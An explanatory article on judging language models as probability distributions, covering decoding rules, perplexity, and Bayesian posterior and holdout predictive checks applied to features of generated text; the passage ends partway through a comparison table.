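# Checking Language Models as Probability Distributions: Posterior Predictive Checks and Hierarchical Models of Their Output

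## What does it mean to judge a language model as a probability distribution?

A language model is a statistical model of text. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. Multiplying those probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so a language model is formally a probability distribution over texts. But developers mostly compare language models by single scores, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly, or perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text it did not see in training. Statisticians also practice model criticism, which means finding out in what ways a fitted model fails to reproduce real data. They usually simulate data from the model and compare chosen features of it with the same features of the real data. To do this with a language model, one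 first has to specify which distribution to check, because the text a user reads seldom comes from the model's unaltered probabilities.

### From next tokens to whole texts

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the probability of a text $w_1, \dots, w_T$ under a model with parameters $\theta$ as

$$P_\theta(w_1,\dots,w_T) = P_\theta(w_1)\times P_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1)\times P_\theta(w_3 \mid w_1,w_2)\times\cdots\times P_\theta(w_T \mid w_1,\dots,w_{T-1}).$$

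Suppose a model gives "the" a probability of 0.05 as the first token, "cat" 0.01 after "the", "sat" 0.1 after "the cat", and the end-of-text marker 0.02 after "the cat sat". Multiplying these gives the complete text "the cat sat" a probability of one in a million. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{470}$ texts of a hundred tokens, far too many to list a probability for each. Multiplication makes such a list unnecessary, since the model only has to supply one set of next-token probabilities at a time.

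The same product can be used to draw a text from the model. Ancestral sampling picks the first token at random according to the model's probabilities for an opening, then picks each later token according to the probabilities given the tokens so far, until it picks the end marker. Each text comes up with exactly the probability the model assigns it, which is why Aboulalaâ calls this method the correct choice for studying the distribution itself.

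Sampling directly from the model's probabilities is often a poor choice for a product. Every token has some probability at every step, and in Aboulalaâ's illustration the implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3%. Over 500 tokens, the model is then almost certain to produce at least one of them, and it becomes part of the context for everything after it. Developers therefore add a decoding rule, a procedure that turns the model's probabilities into an output.

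Temperature raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, $T = 0.5$ changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while $T = 1$ leaves them unchanged. Truncation removes unlikely tokens, which makes any text that needs a discarded token impossible to generate. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, so $k = 2$ leaves two, with probabilities 0.67 and 0.33. Top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold. A threshold of 0.95 keeps all three tokens here, but it might keep only one at a step where that token is much more likely than the rest. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) notes that top-k sampling is the same as ancestral sampling when $k$ equals the vocabulary size, and the same as greedy decoding when $k = 1$, since it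 then always takes the most likely token. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) calls rules that consider only part of the vocabulary at each step "incomplete".

Beam search tries to find a complete text close to the most probable one. It keeps a handful of the most probable partial texts, extends each by one token, keeps the best of the results and repeats. But the most probable text is unrepresentative of the distribution, and tends to be short, bland or repetitive. Similarly, if a coin lands heads nine times in ten, the most probable run of 100 tosses is all heads, yet that run comes up about once in 38,000 tries, and an ordinary run contains about ten tails. Aboulalaâ reports that by 2026 conversational systems had replaced beam search with sampling using temperature and top-p.

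Post-training changes the distribution itself. The term covers the further training that follows the initial fit to a large body of text, for instance training on human ratings of answers. A common version maximises a reward $r$ while penalising distance from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a constant $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

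With $\beta = 0.5$, if one answer's reward is one unit higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by $e^2$, about 7.4. The result is still a probability distribution, but it no longer estimates how people write, so a mismatch with human text may be deliberate. An outsider who collects answers from a closed chat product sees only the combined effect of training and decoding. Aboulalaâ notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose their decoding settings, and that users cannot change the defaults on several frontier models.

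### Scoring one answer

Most familiar scores do not assess the distribution. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Overlap metrics count the words or word sequences that an output shares with a reference text, such as a human translation. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment, describes the usual procedure for problems with one right answer, which is to reduce the model's probabilities to a single point, such as the greedy answer, and compare it with the truth.

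Suppose two models both score 80%. The first always gets the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong, while the second has an independent 80% chance of getting any question right on each attempt. Users can learn which questions to avoid giving the first model. They can't predict the second model's failures this way, but asking it each question five times and taking the majority answer would help a great deal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) makes the general point that accuracy alone cannot distinguish predictable failure on specific tasks from random failure at the same rate. A single run over 100 questions would not distinguish the two models either, since the second would typically score within four points of 80.

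Repeating each task distinguishes the two models. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of medical reasoning, reports the share of cases a system answers correctly on all $k$ attempts (pass^k) and the share it answers correctly at least once (pass@k). With five attempts, both figures are 80% for the reliable model, but they are 33% and 99.97% for the erratic one. Rabanser and colleagues instead average $(2p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $p$ is the success rate on each task. This average is 1 for the reliable model and 0.36 for the erratic one.

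Real systems fall in between. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and found that 19.3% of individual runs passed, but only 13.8% of five-run sequences passed on every run. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, 12 passed every time. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on two agent benchmarks and found low consistency throughout, even with the temperature set to zero for every model that supported it. Small numerical differences in how the hardware computes were enough to change outcomes.

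### Scoring the whole distribution

Held-out log-likelihood looks like the cure. Take held-out data, meaning text from the same source as the training data that was kept out of training, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. This score uses the model's actual probabilities, with no decoding rule in the way. Perplexity is the same quantity in friendlier units:

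$$\text{PP} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens.

There is a good argument for this measure. Let $P^*$ be the true distribution of text. The expected negative log-probability that the model gives to real text, its cross-entropy, splits in two once one writes $\log P_\theta$ as $\log P^* - \log (P^*/P_\theta)$:

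$$-\sum_x P^*(x)\log P_\theta(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x P^*(x)\log P^*(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(P^*)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x P^*(x)\log\frac{P^*(x)}{P_\theta(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence } D(P^*\|P_\theta)}.$$

The entropy term in the cross-entropy measures how unpredictable the text itself is, so no model can reduce it. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. When two models score the same held-out text, the entropy term is the same for both, so the difference between their cross-entropies estimates the difference between their divergences, and the ranking is meaningful. The absolute level is much less meaningful, because nobody knows the entropy of English well enough to separate the two terms. A cross-entropy of 2.3 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information under natural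 logarithms) could be 2.2 nats of entropy and 0.1 of divergence, or 1.3 and 1.0.

The direction of the divergence also affects which errors it penalizes most. It weights each term by $P^*(x)$, so it heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to something people do write. It penalizes probability given to gibberish only indirectly, because that leaves less for real text.

How little that can cost is the subject of an argument that Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Let $p$ be an excellent model and $q$ pure noise, and build a mixture that draws a whole document from $p$ with probability 1% and from $q$ with probability 99%. Then

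$$\log\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\big] \;\ge\; \log\big[0.01\,p(x)\big] \;=\; \log p(x) - \ln 100.$$

The mixture produces rubbish 99 times out of 100, yet it loses at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats per document. For a document of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0046 nats per token, which raises a perplexity of 10 to about 10.05. Theis and colleagues made this argument about images, where the log-likelihoods of rival models could differ by thousands of nats, but it doesn't depend on the data being images.

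A lookup table that returns random training examples has the opposite problem: its samples are flawless, but its likelihood on new data is terrible. If that table replaces the noise in the mixture, the output looks real 99% of the time, with the same 4.6-nat loss in log-likelihood. A model's likelihood can therefore be almost completely unrelated to how real its samples look.

Theis and colleagues point out that the mixture could still work well in applications where the input is fixed. Suppose the noise picks evenly among 50,000 tokens and the good model has a perplexity of 10. Each token of real text then favours the good model by about 8.5 nats, while the mixture's initial odds of 99 to 1 favour the noise by only $\ln 99$, or about 4.6 nats. After one token of a typical prompt, the good model already has a weight of about 98%, and after two the weight of the noise is negligible. Someone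 who only continues human prompts would therefore hardly notice the defect, even though about 99% of documents generated from nothing would be noise.

Actual language models have a milder fault of the same kind, and a prompt does not remove it. Held-out likelihood scores each next-token prediction after human-written text, but during generation more and more of the preceding text is the model's own output. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave models from four families 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a program and let them continue by ancestral sampling for up to 1,024 tokens. On the human continuations, the average loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly. On the models' own continuations, the entropy per token, which should match that loss, started close to it and then climbed, a sign that errors were accumulating.

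The mismatch on prose barely shrank as models grew, scaling roughly as model size to the power −0.05, compared with −0.3 for code. Lowering the temperature and instruction tuning (post-training on following requests) each eliminated the mismatch, though instruction tuning overcorrected in the largest models. Both also raised the loss on human text, so a developer who tracked only perplexity would have concluded that they made the model worse.

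Generative perplexity, a similarly named measure, does score generated text, but only by how predictable it is to a second language model, and predictable text is easy to produce. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), four samplers that involved no training achieved competitive scores. Yet they scored at or below 0.010 on MAUVE, which measures how closely the distributions of generated and human text agree and has a minimum of zero. To catch repetition, researchers often also report the variety of words within each text, but the two measures together still constrain the distribution very little. *Open CDLM* (2026) proves that for any distribution over a finite collection of texts of equal length, some distribution on at most three of those texts has exactly the same values on both measures. A larger sample does not help, because it only estimates the same two averages more precisely.

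### Estimation and criticism

Statisticians met the same difficulty with much smaller models. *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) works through an example hardly more complex than a coin toss, using most of the Bayesian vocabulary needed to criticize language models.

Suppose a five-sided spinning top has one marked side, and let $\theta$ be the unknown chance that it lands there. The prior is a distribution for $\theta$ that represents what one believes before spinning. Box's prior has a mean of 0.2 and carries as much weight as if the top had already landed on the marked side in 4 of 20 spins. The top then lands there in 3 of 10 new spins. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with these results to give the posterior, which is the distribution of $\theta$ given the data. The posterior is equivalent to 7 successes in 30 spins and has a mean of 0.23.

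The posterior predictive distribution is the distribution of new data after averaging over the remaining uncertainty about $\theta$. For the next ten spins, its standard deviation is about 1.5 successes. Fixing $\theta$ at 0.23 would give 1.3, which is too small because it ignores that uncertainty.

Suppose instead that the ten spins had given eight successes. We could still calculate a posterior, comparable to 12 successes in 30 spins with a mean of 0.4, and it wouldn't show that anything was wrong. To see the problem, we can check the result against the distribution of outcomes that the model implied before the spins. Under that distribution, results no more probable than eight successes have a combined probability of 0.0013. The corresponding probability for three successes is unremarkable (Box prints 0.42, though his formula gives 0.49). Eight successes therefore cast doubt on the assumptions,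 especially the prior.

Box had set out the general scheme in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). A model, prior included, factors into two parts:

$$p(y,\theta) = p(\theta \mid y)\,p(y).$$

Statisticians use the posterior $p(\theta \mid y)$ to estimate $\theta$, assuming the model is right. They use the predictive distribution $p(y)$ to criticize the model, which means questioning that assumption. Formal predictive checks grew out of this distinction between estimation and criticism.

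Box argues that Bayes' theorem can't also do the work of model criticism, because computing which of several models is most probable only ranks the models already on the list. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If a fourth that nobody had thought of were a thousand times more probable than those three together, including it would reduce the leading candidate's probability to about 0.001. Ranking language models by perplexity has the same weakness, since the best model on the list may still be wrong in some way that matters, and its rank doesn't show where.

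Several tops from one workshop would each have their own $\theta$, but the tops would presumably resemble one another. A hierarchical model expresses this by giving each group its own parameters and drawing them from a shared distribution estimated from the data, so the estimate for a top with few spins also uses data from the other tops. Box's examples of such groups are varieties of wheat and breeds of chicken. He warns that the shared distribution is an assumption. It would suit successive batches of a chemical badly, because their yields may drift over time, and it would be absurd for a collection that combined wheat, chickens and chemicals. In a study of language models, the groups might be human text and the output of several decoding rules, or the separate tasks in a benchmark, and Box's warning applies to them too.

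Language models are in one way convenient to criticize, because training normally produces a single setting of the parameters instead of a posterior. No averaging over parameters is needed, and ancestral sampling can generate as much simulated data as compute allows. The true distribution of text almost surely lies outside anything the network can represent, so the model will be wrong somewhere. Blei (2011), in the lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks*, therefore asks both whether a model is good enough and in what ways it is not. He complained that machine learning had supplied many new components for building models but little guidance on diagnosing them.

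Barkhof and Aziz (2022), in *Statistical Model Criticism of Variational Auto-Encoders*, took up that task for neural models of images and English sentences. They warn against treating criticism as a pass-or-fail test, because almost any model will eventually fail if the search for discrepancies is flexible enough. They prefer to measure how far each model departs from real data on features the user chooses, which can show that a model is better than another in some respects and worse in others.

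## How does a posterior predictive check work?

Box checked his model of the spinning top by comparing the eight successes with what the model predicted before any spins. Such a comparison depends heavily on the prior, which analysts often leave vague because they expect the data to outweigh it. A posterior predictive check (PPC) instead uses data sets simulated from the fitted model's predictions, called the posterior predictive distribution.

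*Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (Gelman, Meng and Stern, 1996) gives an example in which predictions made before and after fitting a model disagree. The model treats 100 observations as normal with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which before the fit could be anything between −100,000 and 100,000. The observations average 5.1 and the largest is 8.1. Before the fit, the model predicts a largest value (ignoring signs) in the tens of thousands, so 8.1 looks far too small. After the fit, the mean is almost certainly close to 5.1, and 149 of 1,000 simulated data sets contained a value above 8.1, so the largest observation is somewhat high but not worrying.

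Gelman and colleagues trace the idea to a 1967 paper by Guttman, and its formal definition to Rubin's 1984 paper *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician*. Rubin argued that, besides applying Bayes' theorem, Bayesian statisticians should calculate how often various results would occur if a study were repeated.

### The procedure

Let $y$ be the real data, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $T$ the test statistic, which reduces a data set to one number.

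1. Fit the model and draw many values of $\theta$ from the posterior $p(\theta \mid y)$.
2. For each value, simulate a replicate data set $y^{\text{rep}}$ of the same size as the real one.
3. Compute $T$ on every replicate.
4. Compute $T(y)$ and see where it falls among the replicate values.

The posterior predictive p-value expresses that position as a tail probability:

$$p = P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\big) = \int P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid \theta\big)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta.$$

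To estimate the p-value, one counts the share of replicates whose statistic is at least as large as the real one. A share near 0 means the real value is larger than almost all the replicated values, and a share near 1 means it is smaller than almost all of them. Gelman and colleagues recommend plotting the real value against the replicates whenever possible, because a p-value alone doesn't show how large the difference is. For mean sentence length, a p-value of 0.001 could come from generated sentences that are 10% too short or 70% too short.

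The analyst also has to decide what stays the same across replicates. For text, this might be the number of documents, their lengths or the prompts that start them. If every replicate document has the same length as its real counterpart, the check can't reveal that a model writes documents of the wrong length.

### An example with sentence lengths

Suppose a sample of 200 sentences has a mean length of 22 words and a variance of 160. The simplest model for counts is the Poisson distribution, whose single parameter $\lambda$ is both its mean and its variance. With a vague prior, the posterior for $\lambda$ centres on 22 with a standard deviation of about 0.33.

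To make one replicate, we draw a value of $\lambda$, perhaps 22.3, and then draw 200 sentence lengths from the Poisson distribution with that mean. The means of a thousand such replicates cluster around 22, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The real mean falls in the middle of them, so the p-value is about 0.5 and the Poisson model passes the check on the mean. The variances of the replicates also cluster around 22, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The real variance is 160, about 60 standard deviations higher. No replicate comes close to it, so the p-value is 0 and the model fails the check on the variance.

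This failure suggests a repair. Real sentences vary in length far more than a single rate allows, so we can give each sentence its own Poisson rate and draw the rates from a Gamma distribution. In this Gamma-Poisson model, with mean $\mu$ and shape $k$, the variance of the lengths is

$$\text{Var}(y) = \mu + \frac{\mu^2}{k}.$$

With $\mu = 22$, a variance of 160 requires $484/k = 138$, so the shape $k$ is about 3.5. After we fit both parameters, the replicate means lie near 22 with a spread of about 1.3, and the replicate variances lie near 160 with a spread of about 30, so the Gamma-Poisson model passes both checks. We can use a hierarchical version of this model to compare human and generated text, as we explain in a later section.

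The model passes both checks but may still describe prose poorly. Shuffling the 200 sentences would change neither the mean nor the variance of their lengths, so neither check could detect that long sentences tend to come in runs. The next section covers which statistics suit text.

### Discrepancies that depend on the parameters

So far $T$ has depended only on the data. Gelman and colleagues extended the method to discrepancies $D(y;\theta)$, which measure how far a data set lies from what the model predicts at particular parameter values. Their motivating example was a brain scan that sorted about 6 million gamma-ray counts into 22,464 bins. The best-fitting image had a total squared error, scaled by the expected noise, of about 30,000. Noise alone could hardly produce more than 23,000, so the model was clearly wrong. An error of 20,000 from a better model would still have been suspicious,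 because fitting a whole image to the counts lowers the error, and no standard formula gave the size of that reduction.

Their solution changes the procedure slightly. For each posterior draw $\theta_j$, one simulates a replicate and computes the discrepancy twice with the same $\theta_j$, for the real data and for the replicate. The p-value is the share of draws in which the replicate has the larger discrepancy:

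$$p = P\big(D(y^{\text{rep}};\theta) \ge D(y;\theta) \mid y\big).$$

For the Poisson model of sentence lengths, a natural discrepancy is $\sum_i (y_i-\lambda)^2/\lambda$. Its value is near 200 for each replicate, or about one per sentence, but about 1,450 for the real data. This kind of check takes little computation because the analyst never has to refit the model to a replicate.

The same paper applies the check to deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64, using a model in which the death rate rises faster and faster with age. The p-value was an inconclusive 6.3%, but the plots were more informative. They showed that at the oldest ages the replicates mostly had more deaths than the real data. The paper suggests that the insurer had screened out some high-risk older people, and an analyst could use that information to build a better model.

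In a linear model with a vague prior, parameter-dependent discrepancies make a check more lenient. For example, suppose a model has 200 parameters and 250 observations. If the analyst measures the squared error at the best-fitting parameters, a correct model should give about 50, with a standard deviation of 10, so an observed 80 is three standard deviations too high. If the analyst uses posterior draws, the equivalent standard deviation is 30, so 80 is unremarkable. Gelman and colleagues defend this result, arguing that an excess of 30 is small for 250 observations and may not harm any practical inference. Other statisticians think posterior predictive checks are too lenient in general.

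### Using the data twice

The Gamma-Poisson model had one parameter to match the mean and another to match the variance, so it was very unlikely to fail either check. This illustrates the main objection to PPCs, which is that they use the same data to produce the reference distribution and to calculate the value compared with it.

Critics object that posterior predictive p-values generally aren't calibrated, as Bayarri and Berger, and separately Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura, showed in 2000. A calibrated p-value is uniform between 0 and 1 over repeated data sets when the model is correct, so it falls below 0.05 in 5% of them. Posterior predictive p-values tend to bunch around 0.5 instead, so a rule such as "reject below 0.05" rejects too rarely.

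Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2024), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, work through an extreme case. The model is normal with a known variance $\sigma^2$ and an unknown mean, and the test statistic is the sample mean $\bar y$. With a vague prior and $n$ observations, the replicate means follow

$$\bar y^{\text{rep}} \mid y \sim N\big(\bar y,\ 2\sigma^2/n\big).$$

This distribution centres on the observed mean whatever the data look like, so the p-value is always about 0.5. This is true even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces such extreme values that its sample mean never converges. The sentence-length check on the mean has the same weakness. It would have passed the Poisson model whether the real variance was 16, 160 or 1,600.

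One could try to correct the p-value after calculating it. Robins and colleagues treated each replicate as if it were real data, calculated its posterior predictive p-value, and located the original p-value among the results. In *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005) proposed a similar correction with data sets simulated from the prior predictive distribution. Both methods restore uniformity, but they can't add information that the original p-value lacked. In the example with the sample mean, Moran and colleagues show that the corrected p-values are uniform for both normal and Cauchy data, so they still don't detect the wrong model.

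*Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) describes a more recent alternative. The method uses the fitted model to derive values that are independent and uniform if the model is correct, then tests whether they are. Its p-values are calibrated for data sets of any size, apart from errors in approximating the posterior.

### What is a check for?

Gelman (2013), in *Two simple examples for understanding posterior p-values*, replies that calibration is the wrong standard for this purpose. He assumes that every model he uses is false, so he wants to learn where a fitted model's predictions differ systematically from the data, not to reject false models as often as possible. If a false model predicts some feature well, it should pass a check on that feature. He also reads the p-value directly as a probability. A value of 0.4 means that, if the model is right, a repetition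 of the study has a 40% chance of giving a larger value than the one observed.

Gelman's first example has one observation, $y = 500$, from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The prior for its mean is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The observation is five prior standard deviations from the prior mean, and a p-value recalibrated against the prior is about $3\times10^{-7}$. But the posterior for the mean is centred on 499.95, almost equal to the observation, and the posterior predictive p-value is 0.486. Gelman considers the posterior predictive p-value the right one, because the prior has not harmed the predictions.

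The epidemiologist Sander Greenland disagreed in a published exchange, *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (Gelman and Greenland, 2014). He argued that an observation of 500 means something has gone badly wrong, perhaps a recording error, and that the analyst should know about it. He compared the PPC to testing a classifier on the data used to build it, which exaggerates its accuracy. He suggested that analysts could resolve the disagreement in practice by always reporting a prior or recalibrated check alongside the posterior one.

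Gelman gives a second example in which the PPC is useless. An analyst who planned to collect 1,000 observations has only 10 and wants to check the skewness of the full set. The fitted normal model fills in the 990 missing values, so the "real" data consist almost entirely of the model's own simulations, and the check passes even if the 10 actual observations are badly skewed. He therefore advises against discrepancies that rely heavily on imputed quantities. This matters for text because many models of documents assign hidden topics to words, and a check on those assignments partly compares the model with itself.

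Gelman is right that a check needs a purpose, and that a low rejection rate is not a flaw in itself. But his defence works best when the goal is to check whether a model describes the data it was fitted to. People use language models to produce new text, so it matters more whether the output resembles text the model was not trained on. Held-out text is also usually plentiful, so it is easy to avoid using the same text to both fit and check the model.

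### Checking against held-out data

The holdout predictive check (HPC) of Moran and colleagues splits the data in two. The analyst fits the model to $y^{\text{obs}}$, simulates replicates as before, and compares them with the other part, $y^{\text{new}}$:

$$p_{\text{HPC}} = P\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y^{\text{new}}) \mid y^{\text{obs}}, y^{\text{new}}\big).$$

Li and Huggins independently proposed essentially the same method under the name "split predictive check".

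Suppose we randomly split the 200 sentences into halves, fit the Poisson model to one half, and use the mean length of the other half as the real statistic. The fitted model predicts that mean with a standard deviation of about 0.66 words. But when lengths have a variance of 160, the means of two halves typically differ by about 1.8 words. A two-sided test at the 5% level would therefore reject the Poisson model nearly half the time, while the PPC on the mean would never reject it. The Gamma-Poisson model predicts the right amount of variation between halves, so the test would reject it only about 5% of the time.

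Moran and colleagues prove that HPC p-values become uniform in large samples when the model is correct, the statistic is approximately normal, and some standard conditions hold. Their experiments also show that HPCs can detect overfitting. They fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to 50 observations. As they loosened the prior that kept the coefficients small, the model's errors grew. The PPC p-value stayed close to 0.5 throughout, while the HPC p-value fell to 0.

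They found the same pattern in 100,000 *New York Times* articles using a topic model, which treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a distribution over words. To check the model, they inferred the topics of 1,000 further documents from half of each document's words and scored the other half. The HPC began to reject the model beyond about 200 topics, but the PPC still passed it at 1,000.

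Holding out data has drawbacks. The check has less data to work with, its result varies with the split, and some statistics need the whole data set at once. The method also misses some bad models. It did not reject topic models with very few topics, and Moran and colleagues point to a similar result for mixture models, where a model that is too simple makes such broad predictions that real data fall well inside them.

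### When several models pass

In *The Posterior Predictive Null*, Moran, Cunningham and Blei (2022) fitted mixtures of one, two, three and four normal distributions to points in three clusters. All four models passed a held-out check on the log-likelihood, so the checks alone gave no reason to prefer the correct number of components, three.

Their posterior predictive null check (PPN) takes simulated data from one model and puts them through the check for another. Let $d_A$ be the statistic for model A. The PPN measures a divergence between the distributions of $d_A$ that the two models produce:

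$$\text{PPN} = D\Big(p_A\big(d_A(y^{\text{rep}}) \mid y\big)\ \Big\|\ p_B\big(d_A(y^{\text{rep}}) \mid y\big)\Big).$$

If the two distributions are the same, data from B would pass A's check just as data from A do, so passing the check is no evidence for A over B. In the clusters example, data from the three-part mixture passed the check for the four-part mixture, so the fourth part added nothing that the check could detect. Data from the one-part and two-part mixtures failed the check for the three-part mixture, which leaves three parts as the simplest adequate choice.

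When neither model is a simpler version of the other, Moran and colleagues run data from each model through the other's check. If both sets of data pass, the models are equivalent for this purpose. If both fail, each model has captured something the other lacks, and the researcher may want to keep both. If data from A pass B's check but data from B fail A's, Moran and colleagues recommend A.

Two models that predict the same distribution for the chosen statistic can still differ on others. Suppose a second model makes half of the sentences short, with Poisson lengths averaging 10.25 words, and half long, with Poisson lengths averaging 33.75. Like the Gamma-Poisson model, it has a mean of 22 and a variance of 160. For samples of 200 sentences, the two models predict the same distribution of mean lengths. But the Gamma-Poisson model predicts that about 31 of the 200 sentences will have between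 20 and 24 words, while the second model predicts about 5.

### Generating new items from inferred hidden variables

In the exchange with Greenland, Gelman noted that a model can predict new data from existing groups well and still fail on new groups. The same problem arises when a model generates each item, such as an image or a document, from a latent variable, an unobserved quantity like the document's topic. The standard method draws a latent value from the prior and then draws an item given that value. If the prior is too simple, the generated items look wrong even when the model represents each existing item well.

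Many developers therefore use a second stage. They infer latent values for a collection of real items and generate new items from that pool of inferred values, which statisticians call the aggregated posterior. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, September 2026) introduced a check for this procedure. The analyst divides the data into a training set, an aggregation set and a holdout set, and estimates the model's parameters on the training set. To build each replicate item, the analyst picks a random item from the aggregation set, draws a latent value from the posterior for that item, and generates a new item from that value. The analyst then compares the replicates with the holdout set.

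Dutta and Moran tested the check on 500 simulated data sets, each with 5,000 training items, 5,000 aggregation items and 1,000 holdout items. Each item was a list of ten numbers that depended on two latent variables, and the test statistic was the overall mean. When the model's prior was correct, replicates from the prior and from the aggregated posterior both gave roughly uniform p-values. Dutta and Moran then drew the latent variables from two clusters but kept a single normal distribution as the model's prior. The check now failed almost every time with replicates from the prior, but the p-values were still roughly uniform with replicates from the aggregated posterior.

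A seemingly similar method failed in both settings. It generated one replicate from each of a fixed set of real items instead of picking items at random. These replicates don't reflect how much samples of items differ, so the reference distribution is too narrow.

Their theory describes when the p-values are calibrated. Suppose the test statistic is the average of some feature over $N_{\text{new}}$ holdout items. Let the feature have mean $\nu_0$ and standard deviation $\tau_0$ in real data, and $\nu$ and $\tau$ in generated data. For large samples the p-value behaves like

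$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{Z}{s} + b\right), \qquad b = \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{new}}}\,(\nu_0-\nu)}{\tau}, \qquad s = \frac{\tau}{\tau_0},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. The p-value is uniform when $b = 0$ and $s = 1$. The generated data must therefore match the real spread, and they must match the real mean so closely that the error stays small even after multiplication by $\sqrt{N_{\text{new}}}$. In the settings that Dutta and Moran analyse, this typically requires the training and aggregation sets to be much larger than the holdout set. The prior need not be correct, provided that the data allow accurate recovery of the latent values.

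The formula also shows that, with a large enough holdout set, the test will almost certainly reject even a slightly wrong model. If the generated mean is off by 2% of a standard deviation, $b$ is about 0.6 with 1,000 holdout items, and a two-sided 5% test rejects about 10% of the time. With 100,000 items, $b$ is about 6.3 and the test almost always rejects. Any language model can fail this way given enough held-out text, so the size of the gap matters at least as much as the p-value.

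Calibration was less reliable for variational autoencoders, neural networks that encode items as latent variables and then decode them. On data with many extreme values, the p-values clustered near 0 and 1. On handwritten digits and stock returns, they were consistent with a uniform distribution when Dutta and Moran resampled the inferred latent values directly. Dutta and Moran suggest that errors in training or in inferring the latent values may explain the failures, and say that users must verify the conditions for each model.

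### Three meanings of "posterior" for language models

"Posterior" can refer to quite different things in a study of a language model, so a reader needs to know which one a check uses.

The posterior can be a distribution over the network's weights. A full PPC would draw many sets of weights from it and generate text with each, but training normally yields a single set, so most checks plug in that one network. This shortcut matters less when there is more training data. In the Poisson example, fixing $\lambda$ at 22 ignores the uncertainty in an estimate from 200 sentences, which reduces the spread of the replicate means from about 0.47 to 0.33. With an estimate from a million sentences, the spread would be about 0.33 either way. Dutta and Moran also treat the trained parameters as fixed in their main analysis, which is partly why they need a training set much larger than the holdout set.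 Language models usually have that much more training data, although theory for well-behaved parameters doesn't automatically apply to a large neural network. A plug-in check also applies only to the network it used, and a second training run could produce one that behaves differently.

More often, the posterior belongs to an analysis model, a small statistical model that a researcher fits to a language model's outputs. If the 200 sentences came from a chatbot, the Gamma-Poisson model would be an analysis model, and its two parameters would have an ordinary posterior that is easy to compute. A PPC would then test whether the Gamma-Poisson model describes the chatbot's sentence lengths. A pass would not show that the chatbot's sentences are similar in length to human ones. The researcher would have to check that by comparing the two, directly or through the fitted parameters.

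A posterior can also be implicit in a language model's predictions from examples in its prompt. Given twenty product reviews and a request for another, the model adjusts its predictions much as a Bayesian would, but without an explicit $\theta$ or any change to its weights. If the analogy holds, the generated reviews resemble draws from a posterior predictive distribution. The generative predictive p-value, covered in a later section, relies on this analogy to check whether a model suits the examples in its prompt.

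## Which features of text should be checked?

A predictive check can only detect differences that change its test statistic. A model that wrote ordinary documents with the words in reverse order would still pass every check on length, word frequency and vocabulary. Blei advises choosing a statistic that reflects what one wants the model to get right. Researchers have no agreed list of statistics for text. They started with features that are easy to count, and some now use an algorithm to choose the feature.

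### Lengths, words and vocabulary

Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, trained several models on English Wikipedia and compared a million texts from each with a million held-out texts. The models included a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models; an LSTM, an older type that processes text one token at a time; and a trigram model, which picks each word using only the counts of three-word sequences in the training data. Meister and Cotterell sampled from every model in three ways, including a randomized form of beam search.

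For most features they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A distance of 0.48 for length means that, at some cutoff, the shares of real and generated texts shorter than the cutoff differ by 48 percentage points. The table gives some of the distances between generated and held-out text. The stopword column compares the share of each text made up of common function words such as "that" and "so". The last column compares how quickly word frequencies fall from the most common word to the 10,000th.

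| Source of text | Perplexity | Length | Stopwords | Word-frequency curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, ancestral sampling | 23.5 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.004 |
| Transformer, beam sampling | 23.5 | 0.481 | 0.323 | 0.024 |
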